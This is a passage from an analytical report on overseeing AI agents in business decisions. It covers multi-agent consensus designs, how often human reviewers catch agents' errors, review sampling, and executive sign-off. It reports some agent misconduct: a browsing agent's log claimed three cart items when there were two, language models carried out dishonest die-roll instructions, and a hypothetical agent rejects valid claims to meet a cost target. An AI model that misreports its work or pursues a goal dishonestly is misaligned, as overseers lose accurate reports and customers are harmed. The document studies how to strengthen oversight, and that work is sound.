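Some designs try to make agents justify their agreement. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) gives the example of three medical agents that recommend the right drug for a slow heartbeat but give incompatible explanations of how it works. The paper's design required each agent to state a claim, name the medical fact that supports it, and say whether it agreed with specific claims by the others. An agent could change its answer only if it saw better evidence or found a mistake in its own reasoning.

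In tests on about 1,000 medical questions, this made the agents' reasoning much more consistent but did not make their answers more accurate. Compared with ordinary debate, accuracy was 2.4 points lower with one model and 6 points lower with another, although both differences could be due to chance. Both models, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B, are fairly old.

The reasons agents state may still help the person who checks the decision. Wang and Yang examined the 50 correct answers with the least consistent reasoning on each of two tests. They found agents citing contradictory facts in 12 cases on one test and 15 on the other, compared with two and one in ordinary debate. They think the stricter format exposed contradictions that vague language would have hidden. If an agent recommends paying $5,150 and cites a clause in the contract, the factory's clerk can look up that clause. This is close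 to the verifiable evidence that the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model would demand.

Another design discards extreme proposals. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, had 15 agents try to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50 while others tried to prevent agreement. In one set of ten trials with two saboteurs, the honest agents agreed only once. When a filter removed the highest and lowest proposals before each round, they agreed every time.

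But the task had no right answer, so the experiment shows only that filtering helps agents agree. The model was very small, and the saboteurs were easy to filter out because they pushed towards the extremes. In the factory, the filter could remove the correct figure, for example if four agents propose paying $5,000 and the only one that read the supplier's email proposes $5,150. Filtering works best when all the agents have the same information and some may be faulty or hostile. If they have different information, a person should look at the outlier before anyone discards it.

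A system can also trace where a claim came from, so that agents do not mistake repetition for confirmation. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a program that follows individual claims through agents' messages. It kept a planted error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

When agents have separate roles, the most direct precaution is to write the important limits into every agent's task. Shen, Zhu and colleagues found that teams tended to drop any constraint that the manager agent had not passed on. If the factory forbids buying from a certain supplier, both the agent that collects quotes and the one that approves the order need that rule. At least one reviewer should also see the original request and the finished result together, because the contradiction in the news system was visible only to someone who looked at both the documentation and the code.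 The researchers suggest that a separate monitoring agent might also help, but they have not tested one.

### The missing test

None of these studies used real business decisions with known outcomes. Exam questions have right answers, but they include all the information an agent needs, whereas the evidence about a disputed invoice may be spread across three emails and a contract. The consultancy tasks look more like business decisions, but nobody carried out the proposals, so the scores reflect a grader's opinion of what might happen.

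A company that tests its voting agents on audited invoices could also test a single agent, a group that debates and a team with separate roles. It would remove everything written after the original decision and give the same files to all four. Each arrangement should have the same amount of computing, because otherwise a team might do better only by doing more work. The company would then count the wrong payments, the unanimous errors and the cases that each arrangement would have sent to a person.

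The test would need to be fairly large. If debate raised unanimous errors from 3% of cases to 6%, a company would need about 750 invoices per arrangement to have a good chance of detecting the change. That assumes each arrangement gets different invoices. Giving every arrangement the same invoices could reduce the number needed.

Choices between suppliers would be harder to test. An auditor can work out what the factory owed whether or not it paid, but if the factory bought its bearings from one supplier, the auditor cannot tell from its records whether another would have delivered on time.

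## Whether human reviewers catch agents' mistakes

Agents often fail to correct one another, so many companies have a person approve the agents' proposals. The approval rate does not measure how careful that person is. If 95% of proposals are sound, a perfect reviewer approves 95% of all proposals, but so does a reviewer who rejects 5% at random and therefore stops only about 5% of the bad ones.

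A company also needs to know the catch rate, which is the share of bad proposals that reviewers stop, and the share of good proposals they wrongly block. It can't calculate either without knowing which proposals were bad, so the best evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers knew this in advance.

### About half the errors, at best

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser on someone's behalf. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

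In the first, participants ran several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Another participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart held two.

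The second study compared three ways of summarizing what the agent had done. Participants saw finished answers, two-thirds of them wrong, and decided whether each was correct.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Text with links to evidence | 52% | 83% |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

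Each summary came with different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable, and the flowchart drew the most attention to that process.

For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new interface and tested it against the old one on 12 new people. Overall accuracy rose from 73% with the old interface to 77% with the new one. The published figures imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the whole improvement came from wrongly rejecting two fewer right answers. They found errors faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. However, when they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence was also higher, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. The checklist may have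 contributed to this, because it relied on the agent's own account and showed a green tick beside a requirement even when the agent had wrongly recorded it as met.

Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. A larger experiment, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), found a similar problem in programming. Its 36 participants each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the automatic checks, and in two it passed the checks but contained a "silent" defect. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

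Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, the reviewers did something beyond the compulsory check, such as running an example or asking the agent to look again. But they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in only 35 tasks, and in five of those they did not understand what it meant. One task involved a program that added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

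Participants who resolved a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. Detection ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the 39% average reflects these particular defects and is a poor guide to how often reviewers catch errors in invoices. The laboratory setting could have raised or lowered detection. Errors were far more common than in most companies, which should have kept participants alert, but they had nothing at stake, and one admitted to making less effort for that reason.

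Professional developers describe similar habits. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers worked. Most of the developers rarely watched an agent while it ran, and focused instead on setting limits, agreeing a plan and reviewing the finished code. Some read every line of important code, but others took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was right, or assumed that the agent had followed its plan. Neither shortcut would catch a silent defect, and the interviews cannot show how many such defects the developers missed.

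### Automation bias, fatigue and loss of skill

Psychologists offer three main explanations for missed errors, and they call for different remedies.

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues measured automation bias by giving 27 radiologists mammograms to classify, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists classified about 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Experience therefore reduced the bias considerably but did not eliminate it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having reviewers decide first, but this loses much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

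Fatigue reduces attention over a long session. In experiments published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. Approving purchase orders is more varied than watching a pointer, so reviewers' attention might last longer, but the work also takes more thought. Companies could limit the effect of fatigue by shortening review sessions.

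Reviewers can also become less alert without being tired. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the pattern is real, a reliable agent would get the least careful reviews, because most of its mistakes follow a long run of good work.

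Loss of skill takes longer to appear. Doctors at four Polish clinics began using AI that highlights possible growths during colonoscopies. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors working without the AI found a precancerous growth in 28% of examinations before it was introduced and 22% afterwards. The doctors were not assigned at random, so other changes at the clinics over the same months may have contributed to the drop. But the result is worrying for companies that expect staff to take over when an agent fails.

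There is some evidence that people who work with agents do not lose skill rapidly. In the programming experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, so skill clearly mattered. Yet people who often delegated work to agents did no worse than those who seldom did. That comparison relies on participants' self-reports from one point in time, so it cannot show whether the frequent users had once been better.

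### Three hundred approvals a day

Even a reviewer with none of these weaknesses has limited time. Suppose the hypothetical factory grows until its agent drafts 300 orders a day. A manager who spends 30 seconds on each needs two and a half hours a day to review them. If 2% of the orders are wrong and the manager catches half of them, three wrong orders go through every day, or about 750 in a working year.

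The manager will also block some good orders. If the manager blocks 5% of the 294 good orders each day, that is about 15 orders, or five for every real mistake the manager stops. Staff who have to resubmit them may soon press the manager to be less strict.

Such review can still be worthwhile. If the manager's time costs $40 an hour, two and a half hours of review cost $100. Stopping three errors would cover that if the average error would cost more than $33, ignoring the delays to good orders. But it is doubtful that a person can catch half the errors in 30 seconds per order, as this calculation assumes. Participants in the third Magentic-UI study took nearly four minutes per answer to catch about half. At that pace, checking 300 orders would take around 19 hours, more than two full working days for one person. An order for bearings may be simpler to check than web research, but a company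 should measure how long a useful check takes before deciding how many each person can do.

### When output doubled and reversals did not

The experiments suggest that human reviewers are poor at catching agents' mistakes, but two findings from ordinary work are more encouraging. Anthropic found that experienced users interrupt its coding agent more often than new users do, although many interruptions have nothing to do with mistakes. At a software company that put its reviewers under heavy pressure, quality did not visibly collapse.

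*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The monthly number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly.

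Meanwhile, human review became thinner. Each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

| Share of code changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Some of these approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the pattern fits reviewers who had no more time to spend.

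*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports the same trend in code published by 224 organizations that work on AI. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on changes made with AI as they had on all changes in early 2024. The figure was 46% for changes with no detectable use of AI, so reviewers were commenting less on both kinds of change, though some of the code in the second group may have come from AI tools that leave no trace.

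The steady share of reverts is reassuring about the company's code, but it is poor evidence that human reviewers catch mistakes. If they had been stopping many bad changes, we would expect more bad changes to get through once they reviewed less of the code. The automated reviewers may have caught those changes instead, or perhaps the code was better to begin with. Human review may also never have stopped many of the defects that lead to a revert.

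A revert also requires somebody to notice the problem and decide to undo the change. Engineers often fix a defect with another change instead. At the company, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all changes. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old defects or new ones. They did find that, in the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is evidence against a large number of obvious errors. But counts of reverts and quick fixes leave out defects that nobody has found yet, security weaknesses, and code that works today but is hard to maintain.

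The number of reverts can also grow while their share of changes stays constant. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4. If each revert had briefly affected customers, customers would have experienced more failures even though the rate looked stable.

Mistakes in business decisions are harder to notice than software crashes. A factory that pays $5,150 for a $5,000 order may never learn that it overpaid. If an agent's refund rule rejected valid claims, some customers would complain, but others would just shop elsewhere. A low rate of reversed decisions could therefore mean either that the agent was accurate or that nobody was checking.

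### Every action, a sample, the exceptions or the results

Reviewers have limited time, so a company has to decide what they check. It can ask them to approve every action, check a random sample, check only cases that look doubtful, or inspect the results afterwards.

Suppose the factory wants to halve its wrong orders from six a day to three. Assume a 30-second check catches half of the errors it covers and a careful check of two and a half minutes catches three-quarters. The factory's software can also flag the fifth of orders it rates most doubtful. That fifth contains 80% of the errors if the flagging is good, but only 40% if it is weak. If checking the flagged orders is not enough to reach the target, the manager also checks others at random.

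| What the manager reviews | Orders a day | Time per order | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every order, quickly | 300 | 30 seconds | 2.5 hours |
| A random sample, carefully | 200 | 2.5 minutes | 8.3 hours |
| Exceptions with a weak flag, carefully | 167 | 2.5 minutes | 7 hours |
| Exceptions with a good flag, carefully | 50 | 2.5 minutes | 2.1 hours |

Checking random samples is an inefficient way to stop errors, because most of the sampled orders are fine. It works much better for measuring how often the agent goes wrong, and a few hundred careful checks a month may be enough for that. It is also the only one of the less labor-intensive methods that can reveal mistakes the flag misses.

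Reviewing exceptions saves time only if the flag is good. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this for Scale AI, a company that sells data and evaluation services to AI developers. They had 16 AI systems answer 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether someone had developed kidney damage after a scan. Each system stated how confident it was. The researchers then calculated how many of the least confident answers a person would have to review for the whole arrangement to reach a target accuracy. If the agent's unreviewed answers make up a share *c* of the total and are right with probability *a*, and reviewed cases end up right with probability *h*, overall accuracy is

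*ca* + (1 − *c*)*h*.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. For them to qualify for a target of 76%, with a margin for statistical error, a person had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes than GPT-5.4's was. Still, the less confident half of Sonnet 5's answers contained only about 70% of its errors, compared with about 62% for GPT-5.4 and 50% for a random half. Both systems' results are closer to the table's weak flag than to its good one. A company might do better with signals that do not come from the agent, such as a new supplier or an unusual price.

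Chatrath and colleagues assumed, without measuring it, that 90% of reviewed cases would end up right, which seems high compared with the results of experiments on catching errors. If the figure were 60%, their estimate of overall accuracy would fall from 86% to 77% for Sonnet 5 and from 83% to 71% for GPT-5.4, which would then miss the target. The assumption also limits overall accuracy to 90%, because no group of unreviewed answers was more accurate than that. For a target of 85%, every system needed a person to review more than 90% of cases. Improving reviewers' accuracy may therefore help more than reviewing more cases when the target is high.

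Checking results lets the reviewer see what happened. A clerk who opens a delivery knows whether the right bearings arrived, whereas the manager who approved the order could only predict it. But the check can come too late. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person in the loop is not a meaningful control if they arrive after the change that matters. If the factory can undo only half of its six wrong orders a day, inspecting every delivery perfectly would still leave three, as many as the manager's hurried approvals leave.

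Reviewers have another reason to check long tasks before the end. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to trace what went wrong in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original mistake typically came about a fifth of the way through, but its effect became visible only near the end. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the task failed. A reviewer who checked the agents' main assumptions early might have found the mistake, though the decisive line in a long log is much easier to find for someone who already knows the run failed.

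For most companies, it makes sense to combine three kinds of review. A person approves large or irreversible actions beforehand, software flags doubtful cases among the rest, and someone carefully checks a small random sample to find out what the software misses.

### A field test with planted errors

No study has measured how many of an agent's bad business decisions reviewers stop in their ordinary work. A company could find out by planting errors in the work they review, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend as a way to keep reviewers alert. Airports test screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans.

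The factory would add copies of real mistakes found in past audits, such as a duplicate invoice or a wrong delivery charge, to the manager's queue. A later step would block payment on them. Reviewers should know that the company does this, but not which cases are planted, and the company should use the results to improve the process instead of punishing individuals. To measure how often reviewers wrongly reject proposals, an auditor would re-examine a sample of the rejections.

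The planted errors must resemble real ones in type and difficulty. In the programming experiment, reviewers caught 75% of the easiest defects and 8% of the hardest, so a test made up of only one kind would have been misleading. Planted errors must also be rare, because a reviewer who keeps finding them will look harder than usual. The company should wait until the end of the test to tell reviewers how they did, because feedback alone can change their behaviour. When Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, which suggests that feedback could be useful as training.

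To compare arrangements, the company would randomly assign reviewers to approve every action, check exceptions or inspect results. About 170 planted errors in each group would usually be enough to distinguish a catch rate of 50% from one of 65%. If planted errors made up 1% of a queue of 300 orders a day, one reviewer would take nearly three months to see that many. Using several reviewers in each group would be faster and would reduce the risk that one unusually careful person could determine the result.

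The company should run the test again after a year and include some cases that reviewers judge without the agent's help. If reviewers had become worse at those cases, the agent would be eroding their skill. If they still did well without help but missed errors in the agent's proposals, automation bias or a heavy workload would be the more likely cause. The company could tell these two apart by varying the number of approvals per day.

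## What executive sign-off does to accountability and governance

A company whose reviewers miss many of an agent's mistakes may also ask a senior executive to approve the agent's most important decisions. Suppose the hypothetical factory's agent drafts a $2 million contract for three years of bearings, and the finance director signs it. The director might check the contract more carefully and reject a bad deal, knowing that their name will be on it. The signature also records who has to explain the decision if the supplier fails. But if the director cannot judge the agent's work, the signature may mainly settle in advance who takes the blame.

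### When answering for a decision improves it

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed psychological research on whether people think better when they expect to justify themselves. It found that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. It concluded that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they do not know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, asks about the reasoning rather than the result, and has a legitimate reason to ask.

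People who know what their boss wants to hear can agree with it, and people who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they did. People have to anticipate objections only when they don't know what their boss wants to hear and haven't yet committed themselves. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

An ordinary executive signature meets few of these conditions. If the factory's chief executive has announced that agents will halve the cost of purchasing, the finance director knows which answer is welcome. The director also sees the agent's recommendation before forming a view. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of managers, found that accountability can lead them to emphasize information acceptable to the people they answer to, rather than the most accurate information. In an advertising agency, for example, the research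 department is likely to favour numbers and the creative department personal judgement, because their supervisors do.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) that students using an automated aid on a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. They missed fewer problems that the aid failed to report, and followed its advice less often when their instruments contradicted it.

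Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling pilots they were accountable had no significant effect on their performance. The more careful pilots were the ones who already felt accountable. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, which covers both groups, reports that people who felt answerable for how they used the automation were more likely to verify it. That result is only a correlation, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more.

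Executives probably resemble the pilots more than the students, since they already expect to answer for their decisions. If so, requiring another signature may change little. It might be more effective for the factory to tell the director, before any draft arrives, that an outside auditor will pick some contracts at random and ask how the director reached each decision. That would meet most of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions, although much of their evidence comes from laboratory tasks rather than busy executives.

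### Signatures that the law requires

The best-known example of compulsory sign-off is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires the chief executive and finance chief of every listed American company to certify the company's quarterly and annual reports, and to state that they have evaluated the controls behind the figures. Anyone who wilfully certifies a false report can be fined up to $5 million and imprisoned for up to 20 years.

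Investors' reactions are one indication of whether the signatures gave them new information. In the summer of 2002, the American securities regulator ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear to their recent accounts. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem's *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007) found that share prices barely reacted, perhaps because investors already knew which accounts to trust. Beverly Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that shares in large bank holding companies rose when their chiefs certified early. A bank's loans are hard for outsiders to value, so investors may have learned more from a signature at a bank than from one at another company.

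Managers can make a company's profits look better by adjusting an accounting estimate, such as the share of customers who will never pay, or by changing the business itself, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed, manipulation of estimates fell and manipulation through business decisions rose.

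The signature alone does not account for that shift. The same law created a new regulator for auditors and required companies to test their financial controls, and the scandals had made everyone more careful. Prosecutors have also found it hard to imprison executives for false certification. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried on that charge, argued through his lawyers that subordinates had deceived him, and the jury acquitted him in 2005.

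Sign-off rules for agents would probably also shift manipulation from one kind to another. If the director must sign every contract above $50,000, a purchasing team that wants to avoid delay could have its agent arrange three contracts for $40,000. The benefits of certification carry over less easily, because an executive who approves an agent's contract may have only the agent's own summary, while the person who certifies a set of accounts relies on auditors, accounting standards and months of work by finance staff. The sworn statement about controls is the part of the law most worth copying, because an executive can learn whether the factory tests its agent without checking each order.

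Britain's Senior Managers Regime makes executives responsible for a defined area of a financial firm. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, about 95% of firms said the regime was improving individual behaviour. But those firms were answering their own regulator, and their opinions are weaker evidence than a fall in misconduct or losses would be.

When the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, the system failed and many of them could not use their accounts. In 2023, the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed and supervised its main technology supplier adequately. The regulator expected Abarca to have proper grounds for relying on the supplier's assurances, though not to inspect its code. AI agents could cause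 a similar problem, and a director who buys a refund agent could apply the same standard by asking for the agent's test results on past refunds instead of taking the vendor's word.

The comparison is weaker for an agent that changes often. Migrating a bank's customers is a single event that an executive can prepare for over many months. A supplier may update the model behind an agent several times a year, and each update could make the evidence the executive relied on out of date.

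### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how responsibility can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and its maker. Her examples include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 loss of an Air France airliner. Public accounts of both stressed the operators' errors, although the automation had left them with confusing information at a critical moment.

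Executives do not fit Elish's description of a crumple zone well. Elish was writing mainly about operators, who seldom choose the machine or the conditions in which they work, whereas a finance director can demand more evidence, refuse to sign or cancel the project. A clerk who must approve 300 orders a day is more likely to fit, especially if the director's policy names the clerk as the responsible reviewer.

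An operator can also be at fault. In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. American accident investigators also criticized Uber's weak safety procedures and its failure to supervise its drivers, but prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver was careless, but Uber had made carelessness more likely by having one person do a monotonous job alone. It is reasonable to blame the driver as long as the company's role is also investigated.

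People don't always blame the human, either. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge imaginary crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car. When only one of them made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have. This suggests that the danger is greatest when a reviewer misses an agent's mistake, since the reviewer's error may distract from the agent's.

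If executives could escape blame by pleading ignorance, they would have a reason to stay ignorant. A fairer test is whether the executive had the information, time and authority to refuse and, if not, whether they could have insisted on getting them before signing.

Responsibility can also shift from the person to the agent. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone* (2026) describes an experiment by Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers from Boston Consulting Group. They had 1,200 finance and human resources managers review identical documents. They told some managers that an AI tool had written the documents, some that an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 had, and some that a human employee had.

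At companies that already listed agents on their organization charts, managers who thought they were reviewing an AI employee's work detected 16% fewer errors than those who thought it came from a tool. They were also 44% more likely to pass the work on for further review instead of checking it themselves. Passing work upward may be sensible if the next person knows more. But if each reviewer relies on the other to check the work closely, requiring a second signature could reduce scrutiny.

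### Setting a goal without choosing the means

People who delegate to an agent may also accept conduct that they would avoid when acting themselves. Nils Köbis and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025). Participants reported the results of ten die rolls and earned one cent per pip, so they could earn more by lying.

According to People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?*, 95% of participants who reported their own rolls were honest. Others had a machine report theirs, and instructed it in different ways.

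| Who reported, and how people instructed it | Share who were honest or asked for honesty |
|---|---|
| The person, with no machine | 95% |
| Machine, with a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Machine, trained on a set of examples that the person chose | About 50% |
| Machine, given a goal between accuracy and profit | 12%, and 16% in a repeat where delegation was optional |

The people who set a goal moved a dial towards profit and left the method to the machine, so they never had to write an instruction to lie. In other parts of the research, people wrote their requests in ordinary language, and language models were more likely than human helpers to carry out a fully dishonest one. Specific prohibitions reduced this compliance, so developers can change it to some extent.

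Executives usually instruct agents by setting goals. If a factory director tells an agent to cut the cost of warranty claims by 10%, the agent might start rejecting valid claims, even though the director never asked it to. Signing off on the target would not reveal this to the director. It would be better for the director to sign a list of the grounds on which the agent may reject a claim, because the director would then have to explicitly approve any dishonest ones.

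The experiment cannot show how much that would help. Its participants were anonymous, no more than 60 cents was at stake, and none had to defend their instructions to a customer or a court. A named executive has more to lose from cheating but may also have far more to gain. Even so, participants who wrote explicit rules were far more honest than those who set a goal, and a company can require explicit rules without knowing exactly why they help.

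### What executives would let through

*AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?*, an article by Dayanand in the newspaper Gulf News, reports that 72% of data executives surveyed would approve critical decisions by agents even if they could not review the reasoning. The Harris Poll conducted the survey for Dataiku, a company that sells software for building and governing AI systems.

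Dataiku's *Global AI Confessions Report* refers to leaders who would "allow" an agent to make a critical decision without explaining how it reached the result, which is different from signing an agent's proposal. A person can sometimes check a decision even without an explanation. For example, a director can compare a proposed price with three competing quotes without knowing why the agent chose the supplier. Dataiku's *94% of UAE Data Leaders Admit They Can’t Fully Trace AI Decisions* (2025) lists a very similar result, also 72%, for the United Arab Emirates, which supplied only 100 of the respondents.

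The August 2025 survey covered 812 senior people at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. They described what they would do, and some of their other answers suggest more caution. Dataiku (2025) reports that 52% had delayed or blocked an agent because they could not explain its decisions. Dataiku also has an interest in showing that large companies need better controls. The result is therefore reasonable evidence that many executives feel able to approve what they do not understand, but poor evidence of how often they do it.

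In the same survey, 56% said data chiefs were the most likely to be blamed for losses from failed AI, while 46% said they were the most likely to be credited for gains. These executives evidently expect their approval to carry responsibility if something goes wrong. Many would allow the decision anyway, so fear of blame alone does not seem to make people insist on an explanation.

### More approval at Amazon

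It is less certain than early reports suggested that Amazon introduced senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes after its outages in March 2026. The Decoder and others relied on a Financial Times account, and *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) includes Amazon's denial that any such requirement exists. Amazon later called reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools false.

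Amazon does seem to have tightened its checks in some form. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes internal documents in which the company promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of its shopping site. The temporary measures covered about 335 systems, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*. They included two-person reviews and executive audits, according to the news aggregator Particle.news. Both accounts could be true if the checks applied to every change to those systems, whether or not an engineer had used AI.

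Amazon has publicly confirmed one new check, mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which it introduced after the Kiro incident of December 2025. It attributes the incident to badly configured permissions, not to AI. Because the reviewers are peers, this is evidence of a company adding another approver, not of executive sign-off.

Amazon's statements give no outage rates from before and after the measures, so it is hard to tell whether they worked. Last Week in AWS, an industry newsletter, objected that compulsory review needs the people Amazon had been laying off. Review may also miss mistakes. In the one outage that Amazon links to an AI tool, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A senior colleague might have caught the error, but might also have trusted the same wiki. Amazon also concluded that its systems had let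 one mistake spread too far, which a company can prevent without relying on anyone to spot the mistake.

By June, Amazon security executive Eric Brandwine was publicly arguing against repeated approvals. He told The Register that people who keep approving agents' actions soon do it poorly, according to *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026).

Brandwine prefers what he calls "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the log records which person it acted for. If an agent writes a script that causes an outage, the person who deployed it remains responsible. Tight permissions and automatic checks are supposed to limit the damage. Hembree points out that Amazon sells agent services, and that customers can run many more agents if nobody has to approve each action.

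### When a signature is worth its cost

A company can estimate which decisions deserve an executive's time. Let *p* be the probability that a proposal is wrong, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, *d* the chance that the executive notices and stops it, and *c* the cost of the review. The review is worth doing if

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*.

Suppose 2% of an agent's proposals are wrong and the executive catches half of those. Reviewing a $40 refund then saves an average of $0.40 (0.02 × 0.5 × $40). Reviewing a $2 million contract saves an average of $20,000 if a wrong contract would lose the whole sum, or $2,000 if it would lose a tenth.

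If the director's time costs $300 an hour, spending 30 seconds reviewing the refund costs $2.50, more than six times what it saves. A clerk on $40 an hour could review it for about 33 cents, which would be barely worthwhile, and only if anyone could catch half the errors in 30 seconds. Three hours reviewing the contract would cost $900, so the director should review it even if only a tenth of its value is at risk.

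The same formula gives a spending limit. A ten-minute review by the director costs $50, so it pays for itself when the possible loss exceeds $50 ÷ (0.02 × 0.5), or $5,000. If the agent's error rate fell to 0.5%, the limit could rise to $20,000. If instead the director's catch rate halved, the limit would rise from $5,000 to $10,000. In that case, reviewing less may save money, but giving the director better evidence could be worth much more.

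The formula omits the cost of good proposals that the executive wrongly blocks. If the reviewer refuses 5% of valid refunds and each refusal costs $10 in complaints and lost business, this adds 0.98 × 0.05 × $10 = $0.49 to the average cost of a review. Checking $40 refunds would then lose money even if the reviewer worked for free. The formula also treats a small chance of ruin like any other expected loss. A company that could not survive the failure of one contract should review it more carefully than its expected loss alone would justify.

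### Approving the policy instead of each case

A director can apply the same formula to the refund policy, because one flaw in it can affect thousands of small refunds. Suppose the factory's agent handles 500,000 refund requests a year, each for $40, and there is a one in ten chance that a flaw in the policy would lead the agent to pay 2% of them wrongly. The flaw would cost $400,000. A director with an even chance of finding it would save an average of 0.1 × $400,000 × 0.5 = $20,000 by reviewing the policy, as much as by reviewing the $2 million contract. A full day's review of the policy would cost $2,400.

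The director would find it harder to spot a flaw in the refund policy by approving refunds one at a time, because each wrong payment might look reasonable and the problem might appear only when someone compares thousands of them. To approve a policy properly, the director needs to see how the agent applied it to past cases, including unusual ones. The approval should expire after a fixed period, or sooner if the supplier changes the model or the number of requests rises sharply.

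A limit on each order does not cap total spending. If an agent may place orders of up to $5,000 without approval and a fault makes it place 40 overnight, the company could owe $200,000. The company therefore also needs a daily limit, and one for each supplier so that nobody can split a large order to avoid review. The payment system, not the agent's instructions, should enforce these limits.

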